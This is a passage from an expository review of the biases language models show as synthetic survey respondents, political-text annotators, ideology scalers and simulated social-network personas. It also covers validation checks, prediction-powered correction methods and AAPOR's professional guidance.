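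Settings chosen for their success on one set of human responses may fail on another. Cummins picked the best combination on half of the respondents and tested it on the other half. With 500 people, it held up fairly well, and the correlation with the human associations fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. With 85 people, it failed: the chosen settings matched the correlation between the two psychological measures to within 0.003 in the first half but missed it by 0.38 in the second, partly because the human correlation itself was 0.17 in one half and 0.36 in the other. Choosing settings this way therefore requires a sizeable human survey, and Cummins notes that it may then be simpler to survey more people.

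### Uses that survive

Synthetic respondents are most useful for planning a study whose final answers will come from people. Argyle and colleagues proposed using them to try out question wordings, choose between measures and plan an analysis, and their first study, on how partisans describe each other, cost $29. In *Using large language models to generate silicon samples*, a review of consumer research, Sarstedt (2024) found that accuracy varied widely between topics and also considered the early stages of research the most promising use. If a model wrongly predicts that a question will confuse people, the researcher loses some time, but the error does not enter the published result.

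Screening experimental messages is also reasonable because it needs only a ranking, and a model that doubles every effect still ranks the strongest message first. Bickley reports that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, as expected if the two make different mistakes. But if the model's predictions are wrong for a minority, researchers may discard the message that would have worked best for that group, and later surveys won't reveal the mistake because they won't test that message.

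Using model answers to calculate a study's sample size is a worse use, although it also comes before any data collection. The required sample grows with the square of the spread in answers and shrinks with the square of the effect, so an effect that looks twice its real size leads to a sample a quarter as large as it should be. Models also understate the spread, which reduces the sample further. Choosing which group to target, as in Chen and colleagues' decision test, is also unsafe because it relies on the differences that models get wrong.

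Model answers are least justified as a replacement for people who are hard to reach, because there is seldom enough human data on them to choose good settings. Cummins argues that if no settings work reliably for ordinary respondents, there is even less reason to trust the results for people who are poorly represented in the training text.

Synthetic answers can still contribute to a final estimate if real answers are used to correct it. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* judges silicon sampling unreliable as a substitute for people in experiments and examines using the model's predictions to supplement human measurements instead. A researcher who has both predictions and measurements for some of the same people can estimate the model's error in each group and correct for it statistically, rather than assume it is zero.

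## What goes wrong when models code texts, place politicians or simulate societies?

Researchers also use language models to label political statements, place politicians on a left-right scale and populate artificial social networks. What a model has learned about parties can affect the resulting data, even though these tasks don't replace surveys.

### The same statement under different party names

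A model that labels a statement as friendly or hostile to immigration should base the label on the words. If the prompt names the author's party, the party's name can also affect the label, because parties and positions often appear together in the training text.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, measured this effect with 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They showed each statement to four models (two GPT and two Llama), both without a party name and under the names of four parties. The table shows how much three of the names changed the labels, in percentage points.

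| Party name added | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

The share of positive labels was 30 percentage points higher when identical text carried the Greens' name than when it carried the Freedom Party's. Because the error depends on the party named, a researcher who left the names in could find a large gap between two parties whose statements were equally friendly to immigration.

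Party names influence human coders as well. The experiment copied one that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer published in 2018, in which ten people coded the same statements. The coders judged statements more positively when they carried the Greens' name and more negatively when they carried the Freedom Party's, but the names of the two centrist parties made no difference. The centrist names did affect the models' coding. In an earlier version of the study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), the Greens' name made a positive label 22 points more likely among people and 46 points more likely among models.

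The 46 points and the 13.9 points in the table are calculated differently. According to the published coefficients, 46 points is the effect on a statement of typical tone, whose chance of a positive label rises from about 14% to 60%. The average effect over all 200 statements is much smaller, because many are so clear that no party name changes their label. The models also answered more consistently than the human coders, which makes effects look larger in this kind of regression. So the average difference between models and people may be much smaller than the gap between 22 and 46 points suggests.

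The neutral statements give clearer evidence that models rely on party names more rigidly than human coders do. Adding the Social Democrats' name led GPT-4o to change 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. Human coders changed similar shares of their neutral labels in each direction, as they would if they were just inconsistent.

Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. But when Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test with 200 statements on mostly less divisive subjects, the party they named no longer mattered. The error therefore seems concentrated on subjects where parties are known for opposing positions, which are also the subjects that interest polarisation researchers.

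Whether a model should be given the party name depends on the research question. The name can help establish what a party meant. A promise to deal with "the situation with the immigrants", for example, could be friendly or hostile, and knowing the author helps a reader interpret it. But the name would bias a test of whether two parties' texts differ.

One large study found that party names had almost no effect on how models scored party positions. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, had models summarise what 235 manifestos said about six issues, then score the summaries from 1 to 7. When they removed the party names from the summaries, GPT-4o's new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones. A summary of several hundred words usually makes a party's position clear, so the name adds less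 than it does to a single ambiguous sentence.

However, the test could have missed part of the effect. Fewer than half of the summaries contained a party name, so most comparisons were between identical texts. The models had also written the summaries from manifestos that still contained the names. When a manifesto did not mention an issue, GPT-4o sometimes inferred the party's position from its general ideology, and removing the name from the summary would not undo that.

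Models can also distort party differences when the prompt doesn't name a party. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared model and crowd-worker labels for comments on German parties' TikTok videos. Every set of model labels showed a higher share of anti-immigrant comments under videos by the centre-right CDU/CSU (25% to 38%) than under those by the far-right AfD (22% to 30%). In a sample of 5,000 comments labelled by crowd workers, the share was 19% to 26% for every party, and it was no higher for the CDU/CSU than for the AfD. The paper suggests that CDU/CSU videos often discuss migration policy. If so, the models may have mistaken some comments about immigration for comments against it.

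*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found a similar shortcut in how models label news articles. In election coverage, an article's sentiment affected the ideology that two models assigned to it, but had no clear effect on human labels. Fine-tuning one of the models on human labels removed the effect. On strongly partisan topics, models and people agreed on the direction of the relationship between sentiment and ideology.

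### High correlations and stretched scales

Models have ranked politicians by ideology accurately. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the names, parties and states of two American senators at a time and asked which was more conservative. They combined the answers for all 5,151 pairs into a single scale, which had a correlation of 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, the standard scale based on senators' votes.

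Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, asked models to place single tweets or sentences on a scale, without saying who wrote them, and averaged the results for each senator, manifesto or speech. The best models' results correlated above 0.90 with scores from experts, crowd workers or senators' votes. On individual tweets, these models were as accurate as the average of about four human coders. Benoit and colleagues found correlations with expert surveys between 0.87 and 0.92 for most issues. Two halves of the same expert panel typically correlated at about 0.90, so there was little room for improvement.

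As with GPT-4's predictions of experimental effects, the correlation can be high even when the gap between parties is the wrong size. The table shows an invented example with three politicians from each of two parties, scored from 0 to 10.

| Scores | Left party | Right party | Gap | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8 | 4 | |
| Model that stretches distances by half | 0.5, 2, 3.5 | 6.5, 8, 9.5 | 6 | 1.00 |
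| Model that uses only the party | 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 6 | 0.93 |

Both models exaggerate the gap between the parties by half. The second scores politicians by party alone, yet its scores have a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' scores. With two parties, the correlation for such a model is always √η², where η² is the share of the variation in the experts' scores that lies between the parties. In this example η² is 0.86, and its square root is 0.93.

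In the American Senate, that share is very high, because Democrats' and Republicans' voting scores don't overlap. GPT-3.5 could therefore have achieved much of its 0.967 correlation from the party given in the prompt. The correlations within each party are a better test of how well it could place individual senators, and they were 0.838 for Democrats and 0.649 for Republicans.

GPT-3.5's scores differ from the voting scores partly because they measure something different. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, ranked as the 38th most conservative senator by his votes but the second by GPT-3.5's scores. The model's scores also predicted political activists' views of senators better than the voting scores did. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) therefore considers placements based on names closer to a measure of perceptions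 than of behaviour. If people's perceptions exaggerate the differences between parties, the model's scores may do so too. But GPT-3.5 placed the Democrat Joe Manchin to the right of the Republican Susan Collins, so it did not simply push the parties apart.

Comparing politicians in pairs creates another problem for anyone who wants to measure gaps. Wu and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns the results of paired comparisons into scores. If A and B are two senators' scores, then

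probability that the model calls A more conservative = e^(A − B) / (1 + e^(A − B))

The distance between two senators depends on how consistently the model chooses one over the other. If it chooses one with 90% probability, the distance is 2.2, and at 99% it is 4.6. A model that is almost always certain will therefore spread the scores out, even if every answer is right and the real differences are small.

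Models differ greatly in how certain their answers are. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated an earlier study in which a model compared European parties by name. GPT-6 Luna gave a probability below 0.01 or above 0.99 in 74% of cases, compared with 16% for Qwen3.8-27B. Scales built from these probabilities could put the parties in nearly the same order but at very different distances from each other.

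Comparing the distributions of scores is more informative. Benoit and colleagues put the model and expert scores on the same scale and found similar distributions for economic policy, social policy, immigration and the European Union. This is good evidence that models do not always exaggerate party differences when they read long texts. On the environment, the experts' scores covered the whole scale, while the model scores were mostly on the pro-environment side. In hand-coded data, few manifestos openly opposed environmental protection, so the parties' texts probably explain much of the difference.

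*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (Corti and Siraj, 2026) found the same shift in manifestos for the 2024 European elections. The models ranked 25 parties much as experts did but scored them as greener. The greenest parties are already near the top of the scale, so the shift could easily be smaller for them, which would narrow the gaps between parties. The models also saw each party's name and were told not to use it, but that instruction did not work in the Austrian experiment.

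### Friendships between personas

In a simulated society, exaggerated differences can also determine who interacts with whom. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) created 50 personas, each with a gender, age, race, religion and party. A model played each persona in turn and chose friends from a list of the others. The researchers then compared the number of friendships between Democrats and Republicans with the number expected if everyone chose at random.

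| Network | Friendships or follows across party lines |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, traits only | 82% fewer than by chance |
| GPT-3.5, traits and existing friendships | 66% fewer |
| Twitter users in an earlier study | 47% fewer |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B went further and created networks with no friendships across party lines. The gap between model and human networks is probably larger than the table suggests, because the Twitter study covered people who followed politicians and were likely to be unusually partisan. Americans' families and workplaces are less politically divided than these Twitter networks.

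GPT-3.5 cited political party as a reason for 87% of its choices of friends, religion for 43% and race for 12%. Party remained the strongest influence when the researchers shuffled the traits so that it no longer correlated with race or religion. The model seemed to underestimate how much people choose friends of their own race and religion.

More detailed personas did not solve the problem, because the details the model invented were also political. It listed "social justice" as an interest of 62.5% of the Democrats and 0.2% of the Republicans.

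### Which parts of a persona make it hyper-partisan?

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested which statements in a persona cause this behaviour. They put 500 personas, based on participants in the 2020 American National Election Studies, on a simulated platform like Twitter. The personas read posts, shared some and decided whether to follow the users who wrote them. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, and three other models gave similar results.

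A full persona included the person's party, their 2020 vote, and what they loved (rated at least 90 on a scale from 0 to 100) or hated (rated at most 10). The researchers removed these details step by step but kept the person's ideology (such as "slightly liberal"), main political concerns, demographic traits and hobbies.

| Persona | Gap between ratings of own and other party | Judgements of party members' character | Following across party lines |
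|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points too large | Almost all good traits to own party, bad ones to the other | Almost none |
| Without loves and hates | Matches the survey | Unchanged | Almost none |
| Also without party | Too small | Less one-sided | Much more; Republicans near a real benchmark |
| Also without vote | Too small | Less one-sided | Democrats near it too |

The benchmark is a network of American state legislators on Twitter, in which 21.5% of connections crossed party lines. Legislators are not typical users, so the benchmark is only a rough guide.

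No version of the persona matched real people on both party ratings and whom they followed. Personas without loves and hates rated the parties realistically but still followed almost nobody from the other side. Once the persona had been changed enough for both parties' following to look realistic, the gap in ratings was too small. A researcher who checked only the ratings could therefore have accepted a different persona from one who checked only the following.

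Michailidis and colleagues suggest that political statements are too prominent in personas built from survey answers. A survey asks people about politics whether or not they care about it, and the prompt then repeats their answers every time the persona makes a decision. Turning an answer into a statement can also make it stronger. Someone who rated a politician 8 out of 100 may rarely think about that politician, but the persona is described as hating them.

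To test this explanation, the researchers told half the personas that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. Political division did not change. As the researchers removed political statements, the personas became more divided over soccer, which suggests that each remaining statement had more influence. But they never became as divided over soccer as over politics, so prominence in the prompt is probably not the whole explanation.

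Removing the political statements only from the personas' public profiles had little effect. What mattered most was the description in each persona's own prompt.

Personas can also react in partisan ways when their descriptions do not mention a party. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) had a language model play personas described by their moral or cultural values and rate 1,075 posts by three Spanish party leaders. The model saw each post without an author and under each leader's name. On a scale from −1 (reject) to 1 (support), naming the centre-left Pedro Sánchez or the centre-right Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by 0.10, and naming the far-right Santiago Abascal lowered it by 0.19. Left-leaning personas penalised Sánchez least, and right-leaning personas penalised Feijóo least. Each group's ranking of the leaders matched Spanish surveys up to June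 2024, when the model's knowledge ended, but the match weakened among right-wing respondents from 2025.

### Studying polarisation with a model that assumes it

A study of polarisation becomes circular if its measurements depend on the model's existing beliefs about how far apart the parties are. Suppose a model's score for a text is partly based on the words and partly on the author's party, and w is the weight it gives to the party. Then

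measured gap = (1 − w) × gap in the texts + w × gap the model associates with the parties

If the model associates the parties with a gap of 60 points and w is 0.3, the researcher measures a real gap of 20 points in the texts as 32. If the parties move closer together and the gap in their texts halves to 10, the measured gap falls by only about a fifth, to 25. Even if the parties published identical texts, the researcher would find a gap of 18 points. The error can also grow over time if the model's information about the parties is out of date, as with the Spanish leaders.

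Simulations can be circular in a similar way. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a social media algorithm divides people. With full personas, the simulated network starts with almost no connections across party lines, so even a very divisive algorithm could hardly reduce them. With fewer political statements in the personas, the same algorithm might appear to divide people sharply. When Michailidis and colleagues changed the personas but not the platform, the network went from almost complete division to substantial mixing. A divided simulated network is therefore weak evidence that the platform caused the division.

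Checking a model against a small set of human labels may not reveal the problem. *Politicized Attention Shifts Amplify Polarization in the Information Ecosystem during California Wildfires* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label attitudes towards government bodies, charities and news outlets in social media posts, after testing it on 200 human-labelled examples. A sample of that size can show whether a model is accurate overall, but is too small to reveal moderate differences in accuracy between political groups. If 100 examples came from each side and the model labelled 85% correctly, the 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy would be about 10 points. The study's conclusion may still be right, but its check could not rule out such an error.

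Measures that do not depend on a language model provide stronger evidence. *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025) used a model's ratings of politicians' ideology alongside scores based on parliamentary votes and an expert survey. If a result also appears with the voting scores, it cannot have come from what the model learned about the parties.

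## How can a researcher test for the error and correct it?

A researcher can measure how a model's error varies between groups by asking people the same questions, then use their answers to remove that error from the estimate. The savings from using synthetic respondents therefore depend on how many people the researcher still has to survey.

### Six checks

The researcher should first write down the quantity the study needs, such as the gap between Republican and Democratic voters' average support for a carbon tax. A study of polarisation needs that gap to be accurate, whereas a company that wants to predict individual customers needs accurate individual answers. A study of persuasion needs accurate changes in opinion, which a comparison at a single point in time can't test. In Wali and Tayyab's experiment, for example, GPT-5.1's personas started with plausible opinions but changed them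 in the wrong direction. The researcher should also decide in advance how large an error is acceptable. Even with a clear definition, the model may describe a party's politicians when the researcher means its voters.

Next, the researcher collects answers from people in the same groups, with the same wording and at about the same time. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) recommend including at least some people even when synthetic respondents replace most of a sample. They also warn against relying only on language models to evaluate other models' output. A small human sample can miss a real error. In the earlier worked example, 200 people per group may be too few to detect an exaggeration of 0.3 points. The check also misses errors that the survey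 and the model share, which can happen if moderates seldom answer surveys and seldom write about politics online.

The third check is to compare the gap, the spread and the ranking of groups separately, because each comparison misses something.

| Comparison | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in scale points | Exaggeration, compression and reversal | Equal errors in both averages |
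| Spread within each group | Flattening | Random variation that looks like real disagreement |
| Ranking of groups | Differences assigned to the wrong groups | Gaps of the wrong size |

A single accuracy figure cannot replace these comparisons. Suppose half of each group favours a policy, and a model is right about 90% of the people in each. If all its mistakes turn "no" into "yes" in one group and "yes" into "no" in the other, its estimates of support will be 60% and 40%, a 20-point gap between groups that do not differ. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

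Researchers should also report how many answers were unusable, because leaving them out can make a model look better than it is. The smaller Llama's accuracy with probability answers on the American survey fell from 51% to 22% when Chen and colleagues counted unusable answers as wrong.

The fourth check compares the model with simple baselines, such as the survey average and the lookup table that Chen and colleagues used. This comparison shows whether the model adds anything to data the researcher already has. Neither baseline exists for a new question. Human experts' forecasts could be used instead, although Hullman and colleagues report that only one of 53 studies in a recent review compared a model's predictions about new scenarios with human predictions. A model can also beat a baseline and still be far off. If the true gap between two groups is 1.6, a model that predicts 0.5 is closer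 than the survey average, which implies no gap, but it misses most of the difference.

Fifth, the researcher repeats the test with different models, prompts and orders of answer options, and publishes the full range of results. Cummins's 252 combinations of settings show how misleading the result from a single combination can be. But agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Repeating a few fixed test questions during the study can also reveal whether the vendor has changed the model.

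Finally, the researcher should prefer questions that people answered after the model's training data ended. If the training text included the survey's results, the model may reproduce a gap it has memorised, and its success would be weak evidence of how it will do on other questions. Using a later survey reduces this risk but does not remove it, because surveys often repeat questions and opinions on many subjects change slowly. A model could do well on a 2026 survey by repeating results from 2022.

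### Correcting the average in each group

A model that fails these checks can still be useful if the researcher estimates its error and subtracts it. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researcher obtains model answers for a large set of people, described by their traits, and both human and model answers for a small random sample from the same population. Then, for each group,

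corrected average = model average in the large set + average of (human answer − model answer) in the small set

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) points out that survey statisticians already had this formula, which they call the difference estimator. The main additions are the use of machine-learning models for the predictions and the extension to regression and other analyses.

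Suppose the true averages are again 3.2 and 4.8, and the model exaggerates the difference, giving 2.4 and 5.6. The researcher surveys 200 people from each group. The table shows one possible result.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, large set | 2.40 | 5.60 | 3.20 |
| Model, 200 people per group | 2.44 | 5.58 | 3.14 |
| Human answers, same people | 3.30 | 4.75 | 1.45 |
| Human minus model | +0.86 | −0.83 | −1.69 |
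| Corrected | 3.26 | 4.77 | 1.51 |

The corrected gap is 1.51, close to the true 1.6, although the model's gap was twice the true size. The remaining error is due to chance. If the researcher repeated the study many times, the corrected gaps would average 1.6 no matter how inaccurate the model was.

Almost all the information in the corrected figures comes from the people's answers. The model contributes only a small adjustment for who happened to be in the sample. In group 1, the model's average prediction is 2.44 for the 200 sampled people and 2.40 for the whole group. This suggests that the sample's average is slightly higher than the group's, so the formula lowers the human average by 0.04.

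The researcher has to correct each group separately. A single correction for everyone would be the average of +0.86 and −0.83, which is close to zero, and the gap would stay at 3.2.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the same correction for a simple average. People can also have different chances of selection, as long as the researcher knows those chances, and the method gives more weight to people who were less likely to be selected. A researcher can therefore survey a larger share of a small group without biasing the overall result. The method also works for text. If a model has labelled 50,000 speeches, human coders can label a random sample from each party, and the researcher can use the human labels to correct the party averages.

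Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply prediction-powered inference to studies that combine people with synthetic respondents. They treat human answers as the standard and model answers as extra information that may be useful. Their method also helps a researcher with a fixed budget choose how many people and how many synthetic respondents to include.

### How many people is a model worth?

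The basic formula can make an estimate less precise if the model predicts individuals badly. Later versions therefore add a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the model:

corrected average = human average + λ × (model average in the large set − model average in the small set)

With λ = 0, the researcher ignores the model, and with λ = 1, the result is the same as with the basic formula. The best weight is the covariance of the human and model answers divided by the variance of the model answers. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, give the variance of the estimate with this weight. If the set of model answers is very large, n people are worth

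effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between human and model answers within the group. The table applies this to the worked example.

| Correlation within each group | 200 people are worth | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 208 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 238 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 312 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 556 | 0.20 |

Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.2 for digital twins, which is equivalent to adding only eight people per group. Even a correlation of 0.6 reduces the margin of error by only a fifth.

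Researchers have to measure the correlation within each group, because a stereotype can produce a sizeable correlation across groups. Suppose the model in the example has a spread of 0.6 and its answers are unrelated to individual differences within either group. Its answers still have a correlation of 0.40 with people's answers when both groups are combined, just because it places the second group higher. But for estimating each group's average, using the model's answers is equivalent to surveying no extra people.

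Flattening, however, does little harm here. With a within-group correlation of 0.2 and λ = 1, a flattened model with a spread of 0.6 gives a sample of 200 people the precision of 203. A model with the same correlation and a realistic spread of 1.7 gives it the precision of only 125, because the basic formula adds the model's random variation to the estimate. A better choice of λ avoids this loss. But raising the temperature to make synthetic answers look more varied does not make them more useful for correction, and may make them less useful.

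### What the correction assumes

The people in the small set must be a random sample of the population that the large set describes. Suppose Republicans average 4.8, but those who agree to take part in the survey average 5.3. Unless the model's answers reflect that difference, the corrected average will also be about 5.3. A survey on its own has the same problem, so the method doesn't introduce this error, but it can't correct for low participation either.

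The model must also be independent of the human answers used to correct it. If a researcher uses those answers to fine-tune the model or choose a prompt, the model will seem more accurate for the people in the small set than it is for everyone else. The correction will then be too small and the confidence interval too narrow. To avoid this, the researcher can use one part of the human data for fine-tuning or choosing a prompt and another part for the correction.

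Song and colleagues consider both assumptions largely untestable, so researchers have to justify them by how they collected the data. The method also requires data on every trait in the prompt for every person in both sets.

Finally, each group needs enough people. According to Song and colleagues, *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that for bell-shaped data, the weighted method beats human answers alone only if the correlation is larger than

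1 / √(n − 2)

For the model to help, the correlation must exceed 0.07 in a group of 200 people and 0.35 in a group of 10. At a correlation of 0.2, the group needs at least 28 people. With fewer, the uncertainty in estimating λ outweighs the information the model adds.

This limitation is serious for small groups, where synthetic respondents would be most valuable. A random sample of 1,000 people includes about 30 members of a group that makes up 3% of the population. With a spread of 1.7, the margin of error for their average is 0.61 points, and a correlation of 0.6 would lower it only to 0.49. Rothschild and colleagues also expect models to be less accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach, which would tend to make the correlation low for those groups.

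Using a correction estimated from other groups brings back the bias. Emmenegger and colleagues warn that an average correction is wrong as soon as the model's errors differ between groups, and those differences are what distort the gap. They propose learning from the other groups how model answers generally relate to human answers, using that relationship to adjust the model's answers, and then correcting the result with some human answers from the target group. For example, if the model exaggerates extreme answers in every group, the adjustment can reduce that exaggeration. In large samples, this method improves on the best-weighted correction only if the relationship between model and human answers is not a straight line.

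### Does validation leave any saving?

Combining human answers with model predictions has produced only small gains so far. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, and that the combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers from each of two large social surveys and found an improvement of at most 14%.

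Better models should increase these gains, but no model can predict individual answers perfectly, because people answer inconsistently and many hold views that do not fit together neatly. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate a model's error would be just as happy with those data alone. At a correlation of 0.2, the model replaces 16 interviews across the example's two groups, and that saving may not cover the cost of the analyst's time. The method makes more sense when each interview is expensive or when a small gain in precision matters, as in some health research.

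*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes that researchers calibrate and validate a model against human responses, then use it to estimate large numbers of averages, such as survey percentages. The model must first pass several tests, including an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the error is below a limit set in advance. An ordinary significance test can miss an error just because the sample is small.

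Collecting this evidence requires many people. If the limit for the gap in the worked example is 0.3 points, the researcher would need about 550 people per group for an 80% chance of passing the test, even if the model's gap were exactly right. Those people's answers alone would give the gap to within 0.2 points.

Validation therefore saves money only if the result also applies to questions that people have not answered, and Rothschild and colleagues warn against assuming that good performance in one use carries over to another. Hullman and colleagues describe a more defensible approach, used by Manning and Horton. The researcher lists all the cases of interest in advance and collects human answers for a random selection. With a list of 300 survey questions, for instance, human answers to 60 would be enough to estimate the typical error in the party gap over the whole list. This works even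 if the model has memorised some of the answers. But it does not identify which of the other 240 gaps are badly wrong, so it is better suited to studying general patterns than to reporting the gap on a particular question.

### Professional guidance

Rothschild and colleagues rate synthetic responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in survey research, particularly when the responses replace people entirely. They see the least risk in clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work and exploration. For any use, they recommend checking whether the model performs the intended task, how well it does so, how much the results depend on the prompt and model, and whether repeated runs give the same results.

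In June 2026, AAPOR's members added rules on synthetic data to *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). Under the code, only human beings count as participants or respondents, and researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". Anyone who publishes such data must identify it as AI-generated and explain how they produced it. They must also state which tasks the AI performed, whether and how people checked its output, and how many people responded. If a sample mixes people and synthetic respondents, they must make that clear in the description.

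The task force advises against reporting the number of AI responses, because that number reveals little about bias or data quality. It also encourages researchers to disclose further details, such as the model and prompts, and urges journals to require them. Neither document prescribes a particular validation method. A researcher can follow the disclosure rules without publishing the model's error for each group, which readers need to judge a reported party gap.

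Some organisations that use polls have set their own rules for synthetic ones. The poll aggregator 50+1, for example, does not collect them (50+1, 2026). It described two AI-generated "polls" that came out in the same week of March 2026. One was by the company Aaru, which said at the bottom of its release that it had interviewed computer programs instead of people.
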